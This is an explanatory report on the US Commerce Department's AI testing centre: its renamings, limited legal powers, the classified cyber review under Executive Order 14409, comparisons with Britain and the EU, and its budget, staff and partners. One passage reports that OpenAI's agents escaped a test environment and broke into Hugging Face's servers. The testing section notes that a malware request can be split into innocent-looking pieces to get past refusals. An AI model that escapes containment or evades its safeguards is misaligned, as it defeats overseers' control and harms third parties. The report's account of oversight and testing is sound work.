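# How the US Commerce Department's AI centre tests frontier models, and how its tests compare with companies' own

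## The Commerce Department's testing centre and what it does

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small office of the US Commerce Department that tests the most capable AI models for dangers to national security, often before their developers release them. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. Since September 2026, "super intelligence" has been the US government's official term for AI at any level of ability. The office opened in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and had another name before its current one, so "the Commerce centre" is a useful label for it in any period.

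To test an American model, the centre first makes an agreement with the developer, who gives the centre's staff access to the model. The staff measure how much it could contribute to, for example, a cyberattack or a biological or chemical weapon. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with reduced safeguards against misuse, or none, so that the staff can see what the model can do when safeguards don't limit it. Testing can continue after a model's release.

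The centre needs no such agreement to test models that anyone can download. NIST lists assessments of several from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The centre also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI at the point of purchase. It writes guidance for other testers too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft on measuring how much a model helps people at a task, which is open for public comment until February 2027.

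The centre has no regulatory power, so it cannot make a company submit a model, fix a fault or delay a release. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said "we're not going to regulate it" at an awards ceremony in May 2025, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Other parts of the government have acted more forcefully. In 2026 the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

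*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, contrasts the Commerce centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and sets national standards that manufacturers must meet. The Commerce centre can test a company's model if the company gives it access, and it has published some of its results, but it cannot set binding standards.

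### Three names since 2023

- 1 November 2023: The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which was to support the department's duties under President Biden's new executive order on AI, Executive Order 14110.
- 29 August 2024: US AISI announced its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they set the terms for access to each company's major new models before and after release.
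- 20 January 2025: President Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office. The institute outlived it.
- 3 June 2025: Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new mission.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated terms, a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).
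- 29 September 2026: Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. By 12 October the centre had become CAISSI.

The Commerce Department wanted the original institute to evaluate advanced models, develop standards for safety and security, find ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers places to study new risks and deal with known harms. In May 2024, the department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* announced a strategy to advance the science of AI safety, spread its practice, and support the institutions and communities working on it. The department also planned an international network with sister institutes, including those of the UK, Japan, Canada and Singapore, and with the European AI Office.

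The change of June 2025 altered much of this. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave the centre six duties:

- write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security;
- assess American and adversary systems, and how far foreign ones are spreading;
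- look for security holes, foreign influence and hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems;
- work with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, and with the White House, on methods and tests;
- represent US interests abroad, against foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome and in favour of American dominance of international standards.

The new remit omitted content authentication and the general language about trust and known harms. The tests were now to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Those examples don't include a model escaping its operators' control, though "such as" allows for other risks. The remit also added studying foreign models and resisting foreign rules. The centre stayed inside NIST and kept the job of testing developers' models, and its dealings with developers remained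 voluntary.

The word "safety" seems to have been dropped from the centre's name at a late stage. Five days before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) cited an early draft of the press release, which gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. A year later, NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of a separate group, the AI Safety Consortium, which became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. According to The National (2026), the agency attributed the change to the consortium's "newly expanded goals", which include innovation and adoption.

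Observers disagreed about how much the 2025 change mattered. Carvao (2025) read it as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and competition with other countries. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the core mission continuing under a new name. The record since then supports MacKenzie on whether the government still tests frontier models, since both original developers kept their agreements and three more companies signed. Carvao is closer to right about the purpose of the tests. The Congressional Research Service sees the same shift across federal policy, from AI safety (for example, building human values into a system) to AI security (for example, protecting it from cyberattack).

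The centre's duties barely changed when it was renamed in 2026. The six listed on its current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are nearly word for word those of June 2025, except that "SI" has replaced "AI" and "NIST staff" has replaced mentions of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. Its subject matter is also unchanged, because under the September order "super intelligence" means whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

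### The vocabulary of testing

A frontier model is among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Under Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the narrower term "covered frontier model" applies to a model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Many frontier models run only on computers that the developer controls, but anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and run it independently.

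Testers examine these models in two main ways, benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a tester might give every model the same 200 programs, each with one known security flaw, and count the flaws each model finds. Because the tasks stay the same, testers can compare scores between models and over time. In red-teaming, testers play the part of an attacker and adapt as they go. If a model refuses a request for malware, a tester might break the request into ten innocent-looking ones and assemble the answers. Evaluators tend to want both methods, because a benchmark score is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get out of a model, and a successful red-team attack is hard to turn into a number that another team can reproduce.

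The attacker in that example is trying to get past the model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop the model from giving dangerous help. One safeguard is a filter that blocks requests about making nerve agents.

Readers of test results have the most trouble distinguishing capabilities from risks. A capability is something a model can do, while a risk is the harm that could follow, weighted by how likely it is. A model that can write a working attack on a hospital's software has that capability wherever it runs, but the risk depends on who can use the model, whether its safeguards hold, whether the attacker could have managed without it and whether the hospital has already fixed the flaw.

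The centre's tests on models with weakened safeguards therefore measure capability. A high score does not show that the public version is dangerous, since that version may refuse the task. A low score is more reassuring, but only if the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's full capability. Studies of uplift, the subject of the centre's November draft, come closer to measuring risk because they compare how well people do a harmful task with and without the model. If novices with a model get no further in planning a laboratory procedure than novices with a search engine, the model adds little to the danger from that group, even if it scores well on biology tests.

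Developers run all these kinds of test themselves. In a company self-assessment, the developer tests its own model, judges the results against thresholds it set, and decides whether to release the model. A company might promise extra protections for any model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. If it concludes from its tests that a new model can't do this, it can release the model without those protections. It usually explains its reasoning in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests and risks.

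AI companies in the United States normally assess their own models, and a government test is a second check that the company has agreed to. In September 2026, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor what they did, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

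### The other agencies involved

Several federal bodies have a hand in the testing of frontier models or in what happens afterwards.

- NIST, the centre's parent, develops measurement methods and technical standards, which industry adopts voluntarily.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls, the rules on which technologies companies may send abroad.
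- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models count as covered frontier models.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, directs the cyber defence of civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities.
- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, advises the president on technology, including AI.
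- The Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House.

The Commerce centre generally handles unclassified testing, while the NSA handles classified testing. The centre's mission is to lead unclassified evaluations across several kinds of danger, whereas Executive Order 14409 set up a classified process for cyber capabilities alone. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the NSA's director the decision on each model. The Commerce Department, through NIST's director, is one of several parties that the lead agencies consult in designing the process. The division is not strict, as the centre's agreements of May 2026 also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can join its tests. Those evaluators regularly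 give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security from across government that the centre convenes.

The centre's relationship with the White House is less settled. In October 2026 the news site The Information described a plan to have three of the centre's senior officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier.

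## What legal authority the government has to test a model

No federal statute gives the US government a general power to make a developer hand over an AI model for testing, so a developer that declines a test by the Commerce centre breaks no law. The separate review of models' hacking abilities, which President Trump set up in June 2026 under Executive Order 14409, is also formally voluntary. The government can restrict a model, chiefly through export controls, and in 2026 it showed that it would use such powers. They don't include a right to inspect a model, but the government's willingness to use them makes it harder to tell how freely companies now agree to tests.

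### NIST's mandate

The centre works under the mandate of its parent agency, NIST. The main provision on AI comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed nearly three years before the centre opened. Under it, NIST must advance standards, guidelines and methods for AI. It must also support a framework for reducing the risks of AI systems, technical standards for trustworthy systems, and ways to test for bias. Its director may fund research on measurement, including benchmarks, audits and a system's resistance to attack, and may sign contracts and cooperative research agreements.

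This authority lets NIST staff design a test of whether a model finds security holes, run it on any model they can download or buy access to, and publish the scores. They can also sign an agreement with a developer to test an unreleased model. But the Act puts no duty on the developer. NIST cannot subpoena or license a model, set binding limits on what it may do, or block its release. The risk framework that the Act called for, which NIST published in January 2023, is also voluntary under the Act's terms.

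NIST has no power over AI equivalent to its power to investigate building collapses. Under the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, its investigators can enter the site of a collapse and subpoena witnesses and evidence.

The centre's guidance, like its tests, is voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It covers cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and gets past its operator's controls. The ninth practice, notifying the government, is voluntary like the rest. The guidance came out in October, three months after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

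Such a general mandate also gives the centre little protection from the administration it serves. The 2020 Act does not require the centre to publish its findings on frontier models. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing them.

### The reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

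The government came closest to compelling tests under President Biden. His Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information from companies. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine or up to a year in prison.

Biden's order told the Commerce Department to require regular reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That was more than any known model had used at the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies had to report on:

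- their training plans and the security around them;
- who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests.

In September 2024 BIS, the department's export-control office, proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the duty to report.

Even this duty gave the government only information. A company had to tell the Commerce Department what its own red team had found, but the department could not use the order to test the model itself. Government testing stayed voluntary. The White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a national security memorandum issued that October, made the centre the government's main point of contact with developers for voluntary tests before and after release. It also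 told the centre to seek early tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days, if the companies cooperated.

A later president could require the reports again under the same Act, if Congress keeps it in force. Requiring companies to submit the models themselves would be a larger step, and the government has never tried it under this law.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a way of measuring such abilities and a framework for developers to submit their models. The NSA acts here for the Secretary of War, and CISA for the Secretary of Homeland Security. The process works as follows:

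1. The lead agencies develop and maintain classified benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities". They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
2. They set the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
3. The NSA's director makes the determination, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others from the Department of War.
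4. A developer that takes part asks the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days (a period that was the subject of hard bargaining) before any "other trusted partners" receive the model. The terms have to protect the developer's secrets and guard against leaks by insiders.
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

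The order does not make clear whether, in the third step, the NSA's director only sets the threshold or also decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it to mean both, and objects that the same official then sets the standard and applies it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. The secrecy of the benchmarks makes this worse, because outside researchers cannot check whether a high score corresponds to a real ability to break into systems.

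The 30 days in the fourth step run up to a model's release to trusted partners, although press accounts described a 30-day review before its public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long these partners can have the model to themselves. A developer and the government could therefore agree never to release it more widely.

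Section 3 of the executive order ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway, because the order invokes no statute, and the courts would quickly have stopped it. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but needs a basis in law to put new duties on private companies. The Supreme Court also expects clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims power over a question of great economic and political importance, and licensing frontier models would probably qualify.

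The limit applies only to what section 3 authorises, and section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, BIS used its export-control powers to force two Anthropic models offline. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court, so a developer that thought officials were running a licensing scheme would have to sue under another law.

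Under section 3, the Commerce Department has only an advisory role, through NIST's director. It leads none of the work, and the NSA's director doesn't have to consult it on the determination. The order doesn't mention the Commerce centre, which now has a clearly smaller role in cyber testing than it had under the 2024 memorandum. The centre's position in other fields is unchanged, and tests for biological and chemical dangers still depend on its own agreements with developers.

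### The unpublished framework

The framework was due on 1 August 2026. Two days later, a White House official said it was complete but did not explain what the government would measure or how it would report results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The official also declined to release the framework itself, which is unclassified according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The official reportedly said that being unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

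White House staff went through the framework with selected companies on 4 August. Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, while sources told Semafor that these three and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting. Both accounts could be true if the final text differed from the draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said the White House had no plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would get the details. The executive order does not require publication.

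*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the policy would not apply to open-weight models, citing three people familiar with it. A practical argument for this exemption is that anyone can test an open-weight model once it is released, so testing it earlier would gain only time. But a release of weights can't be undone, so that time matters more than it does for a model that its developer can switch off.

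The NSA has a key role in the programme. In late August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request in August for the text, the list of participants and the legal basis, and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that companies cannot know what the government expects of them, and that courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify. It adds that OpenAI and two independent evaluators published detailed analyses within about six weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, but that outsiders can't tell whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure.

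The same month, more than two dozen organisations sent the White House a letter asking it to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which helped lead the effort, lists signatories ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute.

The framework was still secret when CBS News (2026) reported on it on 10 September, and it remained so in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could directly affect the UK's institute, which also tests American models before release. The cyber director's office has since declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses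 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The Commerce centre's part in the framework is therefore not public either. Semafor reported in August that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, so the centre's staff and methods could continue to have a role. The planned move of three of the centre's senior officials to the White House could also give the centre an informal say in decisions from which the order leaves it out. The officials would report to the science adviser and the National Cyber Director, whom the NSA's director must consult.

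### How voluntary the process is

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Conner, Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Its main evidence is the order of events. Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". On 8 July the press reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, although no published rule had required OpenAI to wait those 12 days.

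These events support Conner's claim that the government now influences release dates, but they don't show that OpenAI acted out of fear. Just Security suggests another motive. Leading companies gain from partnering with the White House because they help write the rules and become "trusted partners" while smaller rivals struggle to catch up. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations because no lab should make such decisions alone. A company can have both motives, and its public statements won't show which mattered more.

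In any case, this leverage is over release, which is different from a power to test. BIS could perhaps make a test a condition of an export licence, but the decision would belong to BIS, and the Commerce centre could not insist on it. If a developer refuses a test, the centre has some weaker options:

- It can wait for the public release and test the model as a customer, with the safeguards on and under the developer's terms of use.
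- It can work through federal buyers, since an agency can refuse to buy a model that its developer won't submit for evaluation.
- It can pass its concerns to an agency with powers of its own, such as BIS, though without a test it may have little evidence to pass on.

None of these gives the centre an early look at a model without safeguards, which is what it most needs from a developer's cooperation.

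### Britain and the European Union

The UK has chosen much the same approach as the United States, while the EU has given its regulator legal powers.

| | Commerce centre | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for testing | Agreements with developers, under NIST's general mandate | Agreements with developers | The EU's AI Act |
| Can it demand access? | No | No | Yes, through the European Commission |
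| Can it restrict a model? | No | No | The Commission can |
| Penalty for refusing access | None | None | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory powers over developers. It relies on goodwill, its technical reputation and documents such as the non-binding memorandums of understanding that the government signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but its government had not introduced a bill to create them by the end of 2025.

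The EU AI Office belongs to the European Commission, which takes the formal decisions. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. An investigation would normally start with a request for documents. The office can then evaluate the model if the documents don't show whether the provider is complying, or if it wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

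For the evaluation, the Commission can demand access through the interface that customers' software uses or other technical means, including access to source code. Its request must state the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about such a risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce it. It can also restrict the model's availability, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. A provider can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

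These powers are weakest before release, when the Commerce centre does some of its most useful work. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the EU market or into service. Providers of the largest models must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a threshold of 10^25 computing operations, but this notice does not give the Commission access to the model. With a good agreement, the Commerce centre may therefore see a new model weeks before the Commission can demand it, even though the centre has no such power itself.

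### Agreement or compulsion

Supporters of voluntary testing argue first that it can be set up quickly. In May 2026 the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, endorsed a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that developers give the centre access to models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. This would give the government time to identify threats and organise a response, without new legislation or legal authority. By contrast, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not use its powers over general-purpose models until more than five years later.

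They also expect willing developers to give more help. Testers need more than access to the model to run a good test. The developer may also have to switch off safeguards, explain how the model uses its tools, and lend engineers when something breaks. A legal demand can specify some of this, but a company that expects a fine or a ban to follow has reason to send every answer through its lawyers and volunteer nothing. If the tester has no power to punish, the company can treat it more like an outside laboratory. The centre's record fits this account, since developers have often given it models with reduced safeguards. But a fair comparison with the EU isn't possible yet, because the EU's powers are only a few months old.

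The main objection to voluntary testing is that a developer can withdraw when a test matters most. Suppose a company's new model is far better at hacking than expected, while a competitor is about to launch and investors are waiting. A government test could delay the release or produce an embarrassing finding, so the company has more to lose from cooperating than it would with a routine model. It can decline the test without a penalty. It can also say nothing about the model, since under Executive Order 14409 the developer brings a model to the government. Companies that cooperate face delays that their rivals avoid, which helps explain why a leading developer might want mandatory tests for everyone.

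Britain's early experience gives the objection some support. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to government testing of new models, but Politico reported the following April that several had still not given the UK institute access before release. In the United States, no developer is publicly known to have pulled out of its agreement with the Commerce centre. The evidence up to May 2026 counts for more here than later evidence, because the companies that signed in that period had not yet seen the government force a model offline. It shows that developers will join a voluntary scheme and stay in it through ordinary releases. The objection concerns a rarer event, and the record is too short to show how a developer would behave then.

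The James Madison Institute also worries that compulsory testing, like any regulatory choke point, will become a political tool for a later administration. But Conner and Protect Democracy see the same danger in the present arrangement, where officials can influence a release without published criteria or a clear way for companies to challenge them in court. A statute could limit the government as well as the developer, for instance by setting how long a test may take, who may see the results and how a company can appeal. Several bills in Congress would make some of these terms law.

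## The staff, money and partners a government tester needs

The Commerce centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the November 2026 Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Its tests require specialists whom private companies also want to hire. The centre employs some of them and relies on federal agencies and outside partners for the rest.

### What the centre has and what it borrows

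The centre has six small teams, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. Frontier Assessment works with developers on pre-deployment evaluations and tracks general capabilities. Cyber tests for cybersecurity dangers, and Chem/Bio tests for chemical and biological ones. Agent Security attacks AI agents to find their weaknesses, and Applied Systems studies how people use AI in real work. Partnerships manages the agreements with developers and universities. The offices are in Washington and downtown San Francisco.

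| What testers need | In house | Borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineers | Mainly the Frontier Assessment, Agent Security and Applied Systems teams | Benchmark builders at Scale AI, software from OpenMined |
| Cyber specialists | The Cyber team | The NSA, CISA and other defence staff |
| Biology and chemistry specialists | The Chem/Bio team | The National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department's laboratories |
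| Security clearances | Required for at least one senior cyber post | Cleared experts from the defence and energy agencies |
| Computing power | Some test infrastructure, of unstated size | Other agencies' systems, and the developer's own machines |
| Secure rooms | No details given | Other agencies' classified facilities |

Cleared specialists are especially hard to find. In February 2026 the centre advertised for a senior expert in offensive hacking (NIST, *Senior Cyber Offense Specialist*, 2026). Applicants already had to hold a TS/SCI clearance, which covers top-secret material and intelligence under extra restrictions, because the job required access to classified intelligence from the start. They also needed a degree with enough computing or mathematics, and at least a year of specialised experience in work such as reverse engineering. NIST recruited under a fast-track power for occupations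 with a "severe shortage of candidates", and used it again to recruit an evaluator of biological AI models.

How much computing power the centre must supply depends on where the model runs. If the developer hosts the model, the developer's machines do most of the computing, and the centre mainly needs computers for the simulated networks that the model attacks. For an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, the testers have to obtain the specialised chips to run it. A classified test is harder to arrange, because the room and computers need approval for secret material and the developer's model has to run there or connect securely.

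### Budget, headcount and pay

| | Commerce centre | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $10 million | £66 million (about $88 million) |
| Staff | Six small teams, total not given | More than 100 technical staff |
| Pay | Up to $197,200 in recent job notices | Up to £145,000 (about $195,000), except for senior leaders |
| Computing | Not given | Priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing |

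The British budget, staff and computing figures come from the AI Security Institute itself, and the pay limit comes from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The £1.5 billion is the value of national computing programmes the institute has priority access to, so it can't be compared directly with either body's budget. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for the institute. That is about 16 times what the Commerce centre gets in a year, but the Treasury did not say what period the money covers.

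Budget is a more likely explanation than pay for the British institute's large staff, because the two bodies' top salaries are almost the same. At the top of the centre's advertised salary range, $10 million would pay about 50 people, with nothing left for benefits, computers or rent. Both bodies pay far less than the industry. The New York Times found that many of the institute's researchers turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some call a government "tour of duty".

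The centre's hiring is also limited to US citizens, which excludes many of the foreign researchers who work at American AI companies. By contrast, the head of the British institute's red team, Xander Davies, is an American who went there after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

The centre has since stopped recruiting, at least for advertised jobs. In March 2026 it was inviting AI experts to register their interest (Smith, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*), but by 30 September NIST listed all six teams as "not hiring at this time". Their workload had not shrunk, since the administration's AI Action Plan had given the centre 17 tasks and NIST still describes all of them as relevant.

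More money could come from Congress. In June the House science committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill would not itself provide the money, because Congress appropriates funds separately. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the centre tests, has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

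### Leadership in 2026

The centre had three heads between April and July. The first was Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. He started on Monday 20 April and the White House forced him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. The Commerce Department told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that it had decided to go in another direction. In this milder account, the department chose someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities.

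The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July, after about three months. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would continue to oversee the centre and become its acting director. According to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*, the Commerce Department gave no public reason for Fall's departure and expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks". In early November, 16 weeks later, the post was still vacant. Other staff had also left, and the White House was supervising the remaining staff more closely.

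This turnover matters more for the Commerce centre than it would for a regulator, which keeps its legal powers whoever runs it. The centre's agreements also outlast a director, but how much a developer helps beyond what they require depends on goodwill. A company will probably do more for officials who have kept its secrets before. When those officials leave, their successors have to earn that trust again, perhaps just as an important model is due. An acting director who also runs all of NIST has less time to earn it.

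Burns's dismissal could also hurt recruitment. Much of the experience of testing frontier models is inside the companies that build them, and the Post's account suggests that Burns was dismissed within four days for having worked at one of them, Anthropic. A director from Anthropic would have a real conflict of interest in overseeing tests of the company and its competitors, but governments have ordinary ways of dealing with such conflicts. The cyber specialist that NIST advertised for would have to file a financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards. Ian Hogarth, the chair of Britain's institute and an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining.

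The centre's routine work has continued so far. It announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI less than two weeks after Burns left, and under Raman it has issued guidance on AI incidents and a draft on uplift. Any loss of trust would first affect what developers choose to share, which outsiders can't see.

UK AISI has also changed leaders. Adam Beaumont was its interim director in May 2026, and by the end of November it had two directors, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). But it also has a chief technology officer, a chief scientist and a research director, so companies have other senior people to deal with when a director leaves.

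### Partners and who pays them

The centre's largest source of outside help is the rest of the government. It set up the TRAINS Taskforce in November 2024 and chairs it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members from outside the Commerce Department:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office;
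- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, one of which is PNNL (2024), the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. They lend specialists and technical infrastructure, and work together on developing tests, red-teaming and risk assessments. They cover some subjects for which the centre has no team of its own, including nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure and conventional weapons. If a model produced a plausible plan for enriching uranium, for example, the centre's machine-learning engineers would need a specialist at a national laboratory to judge whether it would work.

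Most of these agencies' funding is public, so they have little financial reason to please a developer. But several buy AI from the companies under test, and the national laboratories can do paid research for private firms. An agency that already depends on a model may be reluctant to find serious fault with it.

The centre's two outside partners work under cooperative research and development agreements, which let a federal laboratory share staff, equipment and data with an outside organisation but not pay it. The partners therefore need income from elsewhere, and it is important to know whether developers provide it.

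OpenMined, a nonprofit, signed its agreement in March 2026. It makes free software, including a tool called PySyft, that lets two parties run a computation together without showing each other their data. Developers often don't want to hand over their models' weights for testing, and the government doesn't want to reveal test questions that might contain sensitive information or end up in the next model's training data. Software of this kind could solve both problems by running the model on the test questions in a protected environment that releases only the agreed results. The project is still research. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) does not mention whether OpenMined receives money from AI developers, and nonprofit status would not prevent it from accepting their fees or donations.

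Scale AI has a clearer conflict of interest. The company grew by preparing training data for AI developers, and Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of it in June 2025, four months after Scale became the centre's partner. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company brought experience in building tests, while the government brought knowledge of the dangers and the ability to bring experts together (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Their first product, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, came out in October 2026, 20 months after the partnership began.

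A company in Scale's position could write a test that suits its customers' models, or let the people who train those models see the questions. There is no public evidence that Scale has done either. The government chose the subject, and Scale says it has kept the questions private so that models can't learn them. But that secrecy depends on Scale's own discipline. The centre could reduce the risk by writing some questions itself and never giving them to Scale. If a model did much better on Scale's questions than on the centre's, that would be grounds for suspicion.

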